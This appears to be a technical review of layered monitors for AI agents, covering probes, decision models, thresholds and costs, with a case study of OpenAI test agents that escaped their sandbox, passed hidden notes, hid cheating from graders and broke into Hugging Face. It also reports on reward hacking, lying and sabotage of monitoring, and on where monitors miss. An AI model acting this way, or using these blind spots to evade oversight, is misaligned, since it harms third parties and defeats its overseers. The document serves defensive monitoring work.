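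The best monitor trained this way, based on Kimi K2.6, scored 0.841 on the six benchmarks at a cost of $10.18 per 1,000 transcripts. Ferrao and Kumar used the same base model without monitoring training, read its score from two tokens, and got 0.919 for less money. Qwen3.5-27B scored about the same either way, with 0.831 after the training and 0.839 without it. Only the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, did better with Sinha and colleagues' training, and Gleipnir 4B, built on the same model, did better still. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the untrained models read the full description of misconduct each time and Sinha and colleagues' monitors did not.

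The 0-to-10 scale may have hurt performance more than the reasoning did. Ferrao and Kumar tried four ways of getting a score from an untrained 9-billion-parameter model.

| Output | No written analysis | Written analysis first |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of token 1 over token 0 | 0.698 | 0.692 |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 0.486 | 0.666 |

Writing an analysis made the 0-to-10 score much better but didn't improve the two-token score. Ferrao and Kumar suspect that a 0-to-10 score mixes up how sure the monitor is with how bad the behaviour was. Guan and colleagues found that weak monitors improved when they had more time to reason. These results don't contradict that finding, because the 9B model wrote only a concise analysis.

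Written reasoning also shows the next reviewer what to look at, a benefit these scores don't measure. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) suggests combining a fast model that screens transcripts with a model that reviews them and explains its verdict.

### Reward hacks that Gleipnir missed

Gleipnir did much worse on reward hacking by coding agents. Ferrao and Kumar used a published set of runs in which 15 models solved programming problems with ambiguous specifications and visible tests. Some agents wrote the expected test outputs into their programs. The researchers set each monitor's threshold in advance to flag 1% of harmless transcripts in the six benchmarks.

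| Monitor | All 124 reward hacks | 69 hacks on one problem | 55 hacks on four other problems | 1,823 legitimate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleipnir 4B | 2% | 0% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Gleipnir 27B | 28% | 3% | 60% | 1.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 26% | 87% | 6.0% |

One problem accounts for 67 of the 27B's 89 misses. The problem's specification accepts any valid answer, but its test accepts only one. Most agents that wrote a correct general solution therefore failed the test. The reward hackers also wrote one, then added the sample answer as a special case so that the test would pass. Their programs gave valid answers to every input. Meanwhile, the dataset counts some runs as legitimate even though the agent edited the test.

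It is unclear how a monitor should treat these cases, because the label depends on what the agent intended, which its actions barely show, and the monitor's instructions don't cover tests that are themselves wrong. Ferrao and Kumar tried adding the agents' messages to the transcripts. Of the hacks on this problem, 23 had messages to add, and in them the agent often stated openly that it was hard-coding the sample. The 27B's median suspicion score on those runs fell from 0.29 to 0.22, apparently because a frank explanation made the special case look more acceptable.

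The teacher caught more hacks partly because its threshold was looser than intended on these runs, flagging 6% of the legitimate ones instead of 1%. On pAUROC@20, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, the 27B scored 0.673 and the teacher 0.652, with wide and overlapping confidence intervals. The 4B scored only 0.283, so a better threshold would not have brought it up to their level.

The same problem with thresholds appeared in a simulated laboratory where some agents lied to a colleague to get it to act against its own interests. The 27B scored a random liar higher than a random honest agent about 90% of the time, but only 5 of the 30 liars scored above its threshold. Kimi K3 flagged 18 of them. In another test, agents tried to sabotage a simulated company's code. The 27B flagged 36 of the 45 sessions aimed at disabling monitoring, but 10 of the 18 aimed at poisoning data. It flagged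 no honest agents in either test, but its recall varies a lot with the kind of misconduct.

### Gleipnir as a first line of defence

Ferrao and Kumar recommend putting Gleipnir in front of stronger monitors, which saves money but caps the recall of the whole system. If the 27B had screened the coding runs for Kimi K3 at its 1% threshold, Kimi K3 would have received only 35 of the 124 reward hacks. The pair could have caught at most 28%, while Kimi K3 caught 53% on its own.

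Loosening the first threshold would pass on more harmful runs. Recall never falls as a threshold loosens, so recall at a 20% false-positive rate must be at least as high as pAUROC@20, the average recall over false-positive rates from 0 to 20%. At the 20% rate, the 27B would pass on at least 95% of the harmful runs in the six benchmarks, on average, and at least 67% of the reward hacks. For the 4B, these minimums are only 77% and 28%.

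The looser setting, with a 20% false-positive rate, makes the cascade much more expensive. Having Claude Opus 4.6 read every run costs about $95 per 1,000 runs. If harmful runs are rare and flagged runs cost as much to read as others, screening with Gleipnir 27B first cuts this to about $1.40 at a 1% false-positive rate and about $19 at a 20% rate. At the 20% rate, the cascade is still five times cheaper than using Opus alone, though far short of 229 times cheaper.

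Using the teacher, Kimi K3, as the second stage may also work less well than its scores suggest. The 27B learned to reproduce Kimi K3's judgements, so the two will probably raise many of the same false alarms. Kimi K3 would therefore clear fewer of the 27B's false alarms than an equally good but unrelated monitor would.

All the cheap monitors did much worse on cases that people had written to evade monitors, so the argument for using them as a first line of defence is weakest against an agent that is trying to avoid detection. Ferrao and Kumar advise operators to set the threshold using their own harmless traffic and to test the monitor against the attacks they expect.

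### Decision models and what to pass on

Decision models work like Gleipnir, which answers only one question, but they accept any question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer without writing any text. The company TypeSafe popularized them with Jev, released in September 2026, and Perplexity, OpenAI and Microsoft soon offered their own. On Ferrao and Kumar's six benchmarks, Jev 1.14 scored 0.876 and caught 78.3% of the harmful runs at a 1% false-positive rate. Perplexity's pplx-decider v1.3 scored 0.894 and caught 81.5%, for less than half the cost of Gleipnir 27B on a GPU rented on demand. But pplx-decider can't use prefix caching, so it costs more than Gleipnir when a monitor has to check every action.

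A probability lets the operator automate the clear cases. Software can allow an action with a very low score, block one with a very high score, and pass anything in between to a stronger model or a person. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) sets out when this is safe. ("System One model" is another name for a decision model.) Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated, so that 1% of the actions with a score of 0.01 are harmful. If the operator allows every action that scores below 0.01, fewer than 1% of those actions will be harmful. But training doesn't guarantee that the scores will stay calibrated on new kinds of data, so the operator has to check the threshold on the task itself.

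*Evaluating System One Models for Agent Security Decisions* (Liu, 2026) tested decision models on security checks of an agent's inputs, such as detecting prompt injections. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) reports that in such tests, models with good overall accuracy can still confidently miss whole categories of attack. These are the worst errors for a system that escalates only uncertain cases, because it never escalates a confident miss.

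*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how many inputs a monitor would have to pass on to a second model. Jev screened 47,611 inputs for prompt injections and sent the least certain cases to GPT-5.5. With a cutoff of 0.5, Jev alone missed 65% of the attacks and gave the missed ones an average attack probability of only 16%. To reduce missed attacks to 1%, the combined system had to send 92.6% of all inputs to GPT-5.5, so Jev saved hardly any work. At that setting, the system also blocked 46% of the harmless inputs.

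The figures would differ in ordinary use. Attacks made up 88% of the inputs, most of them from a single benchmark, and the researchers had set GPT-5.5 so cautiously that it flagged nearly every harmless input in an earlier calibration test. They also asked Jev only one fixed question.

Beno got much better results by asking narrower questions. Beno, who works for a company that sells a permission system for coding agents, tested 22 decision models on synthetic tool calls. Each model judged every call against 23 separate rules, such as whether it permanently deletes data. When each rule was a single sentence, Jev detected 89.3% of the hazards but would have interrupted 30.6% of the harmless actions, because every action was checked against 23 rules with a false-positive rate of 2.5% per rule. After Beno added examples of what each rule did and didn't cover, Jev detected 98.2% of the hazards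 and would have interrupted 4.8% of the harmless actions. On scenarios written later, those figures were 95.6% and 6.7%.

These results fit what Yang and colleagues found with Claude Code and Codex, whose reviewers did far better once someone had stated the limits. The results don't show that Jev would detect 98% of hazards in real use. Language models wrote and labelled the cases, and the added examples drew on the same rulebook as the labels, so the test partly measures how well a model follows that rulebook. Beno doesn't claim that the models would withstand deliberate attacks.

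Together, the studies suggest automating decisions about a visible property of a single action, under a rule with clear limits, and sending broad questions about whether something is an attack to a stronger reviewer. Long inputs may also need one. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested decision models as judges of other models' answers, and even the strongest were 10 to 12 percentage points behind GPT-5.6 on long inputs. Shortening the input is also risky. In a small sample of 20 very long actions, ten models caught every hazard when given the full actions, but only 65% when Beno cut each action to its first 16 kilobytes.

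### Jev on 220,000 real tool calls

Olickel (2026), in *Models watching models*, ran Jev on 220,297 tool calls from real agents. Jev flagged 3,814 (1.7%). It flagged 1.6% of shell commands but 14% of file writes, some of which changed the agent's own plans or success criteria. Olickel considers Jev useful as an extra check on agents' honest mistakes, but wouldn't trust it against hostile intent.

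Olickel also gives Jev's scores for 18 reviewed hazards. Jev flagged 10 of them, a much lower share than in Beno's synthetic tests. It caught seven of the eight that involved exposed credentials, deletion of things the agent didn't own, or actions outside the task's scope. It caught only three of the ten in a category called "document contract". These may have been harder because whether a change to a document is allowed often depends on an agreement that the call doesn't show.

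The published scores make it possible to work out what a lower threshold would have done.

| Threshold | Reviewed hazards flagged | All calls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (used) | 10 of 18 | 3,814 (1.7%) |
| 0.40 | 14 of 18 | 12,005 (5.4%) |
| 0.25 | 18 of 18 | about 61,000 (28%) |

With a threshold of 0.40, Jev would have caught four more of the hazards and passed on about three times as many calls. Catching the last four would have meant passing on more than a quarter of all calls, though these rates are imprecise because they rest on only 18 cases. About 1% of the calls that Olickel resubmitted got a different verdict. If that rate applied to the whole set, a second run would change the verdict on about 2,200 calls, more than half the number that Jev originally flagged.

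## Cascades that begin with a probe

Gleipnir and the decision models have to read a transcript that the agent's own model has already read once. A probe avoids this second reading. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of activations, which the model normally uses and discards. A probe takes that list as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

s = σ(w · h + b),

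where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function. Training sets w and b from examples labelled harmful or harmless. The value before the sigmoid, w · h + b, is called the logit.

A linear probe takes very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate text monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

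Running a probe while serving users slows the model somewhat more than the probe's computation alone suggests. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) ran a small nonlinear probe on a large model with 64 simultaneous users, and released each token only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared the model's four GPUs, throughput fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU cut the throughput loss to 0.6%.

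Only someone with access to the model's activations can use a probe, which rules out most customers who reach an agent over the internet. As *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) points out, a probe takes little compute only if the text has already passed through the monitored model and the operator has kept the activations. Otherwise, scoring the text takes a full pass through the model. A probe is also fitted to one model's activations, so a new model needs a new probe. Probes don't explain their scores, though one that scores every token can show the next reviewer where in the text suspicion rose.

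### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ is a cascade that begins with a probe. It screens for misuse by users, not misconduct by agents. It is designed to stop jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The first stage is a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It scores every exchange, meaning the user's prompt and the response so far, while Claude is still writing. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

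z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

The probe therefore still counts for slightly more than half of the final decision, but only for exchanges that it has escalated.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. A harmful exchange may open with a page of harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the logits over 16 tokens, so that a single spike would not raise an alarm, and weighted each position's share of the training loss by

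exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_k),

where z_t is the averaged logit at position t and the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless without a penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a large weight and costs a lot.

A probe trained this way on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as the Haiku classifier on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people attempting jailbreaks, and better than a text classifier a third of Haiku's size. However, it flagged more scientific requests that were harmless.

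The table compares the complete system with the three that came before it. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
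| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe cascade uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier and 8 times less than the cascade of two text classifiers. In the text cascade, the first classifier used a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the first uses 1 unit per exchange, the whole cascade uses 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 units. The probe uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the probe cascade uses about 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units, or about an eighth as much. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add about 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

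The 0.05% comes from a month of real Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, when the cascade ran in shadow mode, scoring exchanges without acting on the scores. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. The figure covers only refusals, so it does not show how many harmful exchanges the probe let through.

The evidence on missed attacks is limited and comes from the paid attackers, who found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the text cascade's rate, they would have found one or two, so the result doesn't show that the probe made the system safer. Refusals were slightly less common without the probe. The probe clearly made the system cheaper to run, with no visible loss of protection.

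Other developers have adopted the method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it.

### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind built its probes to catch users who want help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that the main difficulty was long inputs. They trained most of their probes on short prompts. Their tests included prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which a harmful request sat before, after or between whole code repositories.

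A probe scores each token, and those scores have to be combined into one score for the prompt. In a prompt of hundreds of thousands of tokens, a harmful request of a hundred tokens barely changes the average. Using the highest score instead avoids this problem, but then a high score on any single token in a harmless prompt can cause a false alarm.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
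|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The attention probe, scored by its highest tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest average over any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight. Kramár and colleagues selected the design in the fourth row for further tests. It averages within a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which smooths out single spikes without diluting the signal from a short request. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones.

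The selected probe missed 42% of the harmful requests that Gemini had disguised as stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The work covers only what users send, so it doesn't show whether a probe could flag an agent's run partway through.

In Google's cascade, the probe classifies prompts with high or low scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies those in between. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower weighted error than Flash. This error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and the error bars overlap at most settings. An earlier study, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), also found that a probe followed by a language model outperformed either one alone using the same amount of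 compute.

### From misuse to misconduct

The argument that a probe needs little extra compute also applies to monitoring agents, since it depends only on which model has already processed the text. The trained weights, the thresholds and the results against human attackers do not carry over, because a probe for weapons questions detects a dangerous subject, while an agent's misconduct may be an ordinary command that nobody authorised.

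Alfano and colleagues monitored long agent runs, although the wrongdoer was still the user. They split each run into requests and actions and labelled each piece separately, so that the probe could learn to tell a harmful request from a harmless reply. With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless runs, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces, while Kimi K3, reading the text, caught 72.7%. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on over a million labels from the same process that labelled the test, while Kimi K3 worked from a prompt. Kimi K3 did better on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, flagging 0.03% of them while the probe flagged 0.56%. Text monitors also did better on single requests when few false alarms were acceptable.

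The best evidence on misconduct by the agent itself comes from *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). They trained probes on about 150,000 transcripts to recognise when a model states something it has reason to believe is false. They gave agents hidden side tasks, inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" after each tool call, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". This takes a little more compute than an ordinary probe because the agent's model has to process the question.

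In SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest text monitor, which read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was much wider at a 1% false-positive rate. After the largest Qwen agent began its side task, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the agent's steps than Kimi K3 did. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds on the test data, and they warn that false positives may be a problem in real use.

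This kind of probe detects lying, so it misses an overeager agent that sincerely thinks the user approved a deletion. Auto mode's classifier also had trouble with these cases, because it misjudged whether the user had consented. Neither group of researchers has established how well probes work against an agent that deliberately tries to evade them.

### When to call the second monitor

Anthropic's rule for escalation has one threshold and Google's has two. *Optimally Combining Probe Monitors and Black Box Monitors*, a post that accompanies a 2025 paper, shows how to choose such thresholds on a fixed budget. The system it describes has a probe, a more expensive text monitor and a final review, such as a human audit. The aim is to review as many misaligned outputs as possible while keeping the average cost per aligned output within the budget. The average leaves out misaligned outputs because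 they are too rare to affect spending much.

The method ranks outputs by their log-likelihood ratio. For a score s, or a pair of scores if both monitors have run, this is

LLR(s) = log [ P(s | misaligned) / P(s | aligned) ].

If 6% of misaligned outputs and 2% of aligned ones get a certain score, the ratio is 3 and the LLR, its natural logarithm, is about 1.1. A score that is equally common in both groups has an LLR of 0. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, reviewing every output whose LLR exceeds some cutoff gives the highest recall possible at the resulting false-positive rate. The LLR also puts scores from two monitors with different scales on a common scale. If the scores are independent within each group, the LLR of the pair is the sum of the two LLRs.

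The remaining question is when to pay for the second score. In the post's example, the answer has three parts:

- If the probe's score is above 2.18, review the output at once.
- If it is below −0.01, stop.
- If it is in between, call the text monitor, compute the LLR from both scores, and review the output if the LLR is above −0.32.

In the post's example, the probe costs $0.000001 per output, the text monitor $1 and a review $20, with a budget of $1 per aligned output. Running the text monitor on every output would leave nothing in the budget for reviews. Under the three-part rule, the text monitor runs only on the middle band, which contains 19.6% of aligned outputs, so it costs about $0.196 per aligned output. The remaining $0.804 is enough to review about 4% of aligned outputs ($0.804 / $20). At that setting, the system reviews 93.7% of misaligned outputs.

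The cutoff of −0.32 is below zero, so the system reviews some outputs whose scores are slightly more typical of aligned than misaligned behaviour. It reviews them because there is money left in the budget. If one output in 1,000 were misaligned, about one review in 44 would find a misaligned output.

To find the thresholds, the method tries a grid of possible bands for the text monitor, calculates what each leaves for reviews, and keeps the band with the highest recall. This is practical for two to four monitors.

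The scores in the example come from experiments that Parrack and colleagues published in 2025, and the costs are illustrative. The 93.7% was measured on the same data used to set the thresholds, so it is probably too high for new data. Estimated ratios can jump up and down between nearby scores, so an output might escape review even though both monitors gave it a higher suspicion score than one that was reviewed. Smoothing the estimates more heavily fixed this and lowered recall only from 93.79% to 93.19%. The ratios could still fail in deployment, as a reader of the post objected, if the traffic differs or a scheming model adapts to the rule.

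Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that a probe's alarm threshold can transfer badly. The probe read the activations of a small agent that had just received a prompt injection and predicted whether the agent would obey. It ranked the attempts well (AUROC 0.922), but at a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Other monitors in the same test had false alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0% at thresholds meant to give 10%.

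Part of the difficulty is counting. Each case consisted of ten attempts, and a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt would become 40% per case if the attempts were independent. Operators therefore need to set the threshold by the unit that they pay to review. They also need enough harmless examples. To be 95% confident that a threshold's false-alarm rate is at most α, an operator needs at least

log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

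independent harmless cases. That is 59 cases for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, and the formula assumes that future traffic resembles those cases.

### A first stage that makes different mistakes

The most accurate cheap monitor isn't always the best first stage. Suppose a text monitor sits second, and an operator can put either a small text monitor or a probe in front of it. The operator tests both on 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless runs. (The numbers are invented.)

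| First stage | Harmful runs passed on | Harmless runs passed on | Real alerts after stage 2 | False alerts after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small text monitor | 95 | 500 | 86 | 150 |
| Probe | 93 | 800 | 85 | 40 |

On its own, the small text monitor is better on both counts. But it and the second monitor tend to misread the same harmless runs, so the second monitor confirms 150 of its false alarms. The probe raises more false alarms, but the second monitor clears nearly all of them. Starting with the probe instead of the small text monitor loses one real alert and reduces the number of alerts the operator has to review from 236 to 125. Lowering the thresholds slightly could recover the lost alert and catch additional real ones.

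When the probe and the second monitor miss different cases, combining them helps only if the probe's score can override the second monitor's result. Under the three-part rule, a very high probe score leads straight to a review, and in Anthropic's weighted sum it can outweigh a low score from the text classifier.

Probes and text monitors do seem to differ in this way. On the recorded jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores had with each other. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers, although the researchers chose the averaging weights using the test data.

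However, disagreement alone is a poor reason to choose a monitor. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) had 24 open models look for backdoors in short programs and combined them in pairs. Agreement between two monitors on the backdoored programs barely predicted how much the pair improved on its better member (rank correlation 0.05). Weak monitors often disagreed because they were wrong about different programs. Choosing partners for low correlation never beat using the single best monitor on new data. All 24 were text monitors, so Jha's results don't rule out a larger benefit from a probe. Anthropic's probe was also nearly as good by itself as the Haiku classifier, so being different wasn't its only advantage.

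## OpenAI's alerts before and after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, were looking for the answers to their tasks instead of solving them.

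Experiments with monitors count the cases that monitors miss, but they rarely show how people respond to an alert about a real agent. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the signals staff received and describes most of their responses. Two weeks before the break-in, staff investigated a true alert and let the test continue. The monitors best able to give a clear warning weren't running on these tests.

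### Signals from May to July

The misconduct began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on an internal server meant for software packages. By 26 May, some had used that server to reach the internet without permission.

| Date (2026) | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None reported |
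| 27 June | A cybersecurity tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the software server | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the server, took it offline and replaced it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
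| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The cybersecurity tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI's account of the incident includes no alert from those days. The alert on 19 July was about attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure that were not part of the break-in. Responders linked the agents to the break-in only when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. By then, Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

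### The alert of 27 June

The June alert was a true alert, but people, rather than a model, suppressed it. The responders had worked out that agents in the evaluation were using the server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, but they misjudged how serious this was.

OpenAI gives no reason for the on-call staff's advice. They may have taken the alert for a false alarm because it was traced to a hacking test, where scanning a network is normal. But the agents' assignment didn't cover OpenAI's own server. Auto mode's classifier made similar mistakes about what a user had authorised.

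The responders also seem to have lacked some important facts. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the evening before the alert, but OpenAI describes responders finding evidence of this only on 5 July. Another team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access a month earlier, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the on-call staff knew. The June responders' findings weren't widely known either. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered.

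Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. Responders did act on an alert on 5 July, when they removed the agents' shared credentials and blocked the known routes into the server. After the tests resumed, agents found another way to the internet within about a day and soon rebuilt the message board. The July response fixed weaknesses in the server but did not change how the agents behaved. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

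### Monitors that weren't running

OpenAI already had a monitor for its own coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review the agents' tool use and reasoning after each session, and sent suspicious cases to people. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations, many of them staged by OpenAI's own testers, triggered moderate-severity alerts. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level.

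The monitor raised about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to read each one. It had also flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is a fairly easy test of recall, because employees report only what they notice.

OpenAI said in March that the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. That figure didn't include research workloads such as the ExploitGym runs. A monitor that covers nearly all of one kind of traffic can therefore still miss the most dangerous runs. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside exercise that aimed to estimate what fraction of all agent activity OpenAI was monitoring up to 21 July.

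The agents left about 1,300 transcripts that included their chains of thought. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the research organisation METR later used AI to analyse these transcripts. OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in.

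OpenAI's claim is plausible, because the agents' reasoning was often incriminating. When they tried to hide cheating from the automated graders, they said so openly in their chains of thought. GPT-4o did well as a monitor of a stronger agent under similar conditions. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and hindsight had improved its searches of old transcripts for this kind of behaviour. If hindsight also improved the new monitors, they might be slower to catch misconduct of a kind OpenAI hasn't seen before. OpenAI also didn't give a false-positive rate, and a monitor that flagged every hacking test would have given the same early warning.

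OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from retrospective tests that the safeguards on the company's public products at the time would have prevented the incident. Those safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work, which OpenAI had switched off because they would have interfered with measuring what the models could do. The classifiers would have flagged the agents' answers in ExploitGym as unsafe, but the agents had been assigned to hack, so those flags are poor evidence that the classifiers could tell permitted hacking from a break-in.

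Codex's Auto-review is more relevant, since it judges whether a particular action is authorised. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI tested. The technical report doesn't give the share of permitted actions that Auto-review would also have flagged.

### The security triage agent

Before the incident, OpenAI was also using a model to help people interpret security alerts. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an "AI security triage agent" that works on alerts from endpoint security software, which monitors individual computers for suspicious events. This software can detect that Codex started an unusual process or connection, but not what the user had asked for.

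To explain an alert, the triage agent reads Codex's logs of the original request, the tool calls and their results, the approval decisions, and any connections that the network rules blocked. It passes its analysis to the security team, which uses it to separate expected behaviour and honest mistakes from activity that needs escalation.

OpenAI's setup resembles a cascade that begins with a noisy detector, except that people make the final decision. The logs can contain evidence that the Claude Code classifier lacks, such as what a command returned. But people may accept the triage agent's analysis without checking the logs, and a mistaken innocent explanation would then lead them to dismiss a true alert. OpenAI's description omits the triage agent's model and error rates.

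The triage agent probably couldn't have helped on 27 June, because it reads Codex logs and the ExploitGym agents weren't running in the production version of Codex. A similar agent with access to the evaluation's logs might have found the administrator access that the responders didn't know about. Or it might have correctly reported that the scanning came from a hacking test, which would have made the alert look even more harmless.

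### What a cheaper first stage could have prevented

The dismissed alert of 27 June left a record, so a second reviewer could have reopened the case, and the July responders could have learned from it. No monitor generated the chain-of-thought alerts, so reviewers could not have found them by rechecking dismissed alerts. Only wider monitoring coverage or a search through unmonitored runs could have found what those alerts would have flagged.

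A cheaper first stage could have helped with the missing alerts. Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest, so it had to guess in advance where misconduct would occur. With a first stage that costs almost nothing, such as a probe, a developer can monitor every run instead. OpenAI doesn't say that cost was why it left some runs out, so a cheaper monitor might not have been enough by itself.

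Triage by a weaker model would not have changed the decision of 27 June, because that alert had already passed from a detector to people. They needed more information about the agents' access, or a rule that told them to stop the run while they looked for it. An earlier chain-of-thought alert would also have gone to on-call staff. A day's warning would have prevented the break-in only if staff had taken it more seriously than the June alert.

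Operators can find some clues about where to look without a monitoring model. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the discussion. An operator could check long runs on apparently impossible tasks more strictly, but it would learn which tasks those were only after many failed attempts.

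### The monitoring system announced in August

In August, OpenAI announced a wider monitoring system that works in stages:

1. Classifiers read the agent's activations at every token it generates.
2. If they flag something, automated investigators take over, and each further stage uses more computing. The investigators examine the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of its actions. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
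3. The system alerts people. OpenAI aims to do this within 30 minutes of the monitoring picking up the activity.
4. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. On 7 August, it determined that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it then extended the requirement to all of Astra's tool use. These rules would now cover the ExploitGym runs.

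OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it covers, though this varies a lot between workloads. Anthropic estimated about 1% for its probe cascade, but that system reads single exchanges, while OpenAI's investigators may have to follow an entire long run.

If the activation classifiers cost almost nothing, nearly all of the 20% pays for investigations. The overhead is then about

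f × k,

where f is the share of the agents' computing that goes into runs the classifiers flag, and k is the cost of investigating a flagged run as a multiple of the run's own cost. Investigating a fifth of all activity at the same cost as the original runs would come to 20%. So would investigating 5% of it at four times the cost. The announcement gives neither number, so the 20% can't show how selective the first stage is.

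### Is an hour fast enough?

Under these rules, a dangerous run could continue for an hour after the monitoring detects it, or longer if the alert is late. On 11 July, within half an hour of starting an attack, agents used it to obtain credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems and shared them on the message board. But they took nearly 13 hours to get from a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Paging staff after the first theft would have been too late to stop it but early enough to limit the damage. To prevent the theft, staff would have had to act on the warning signs of the previous days.

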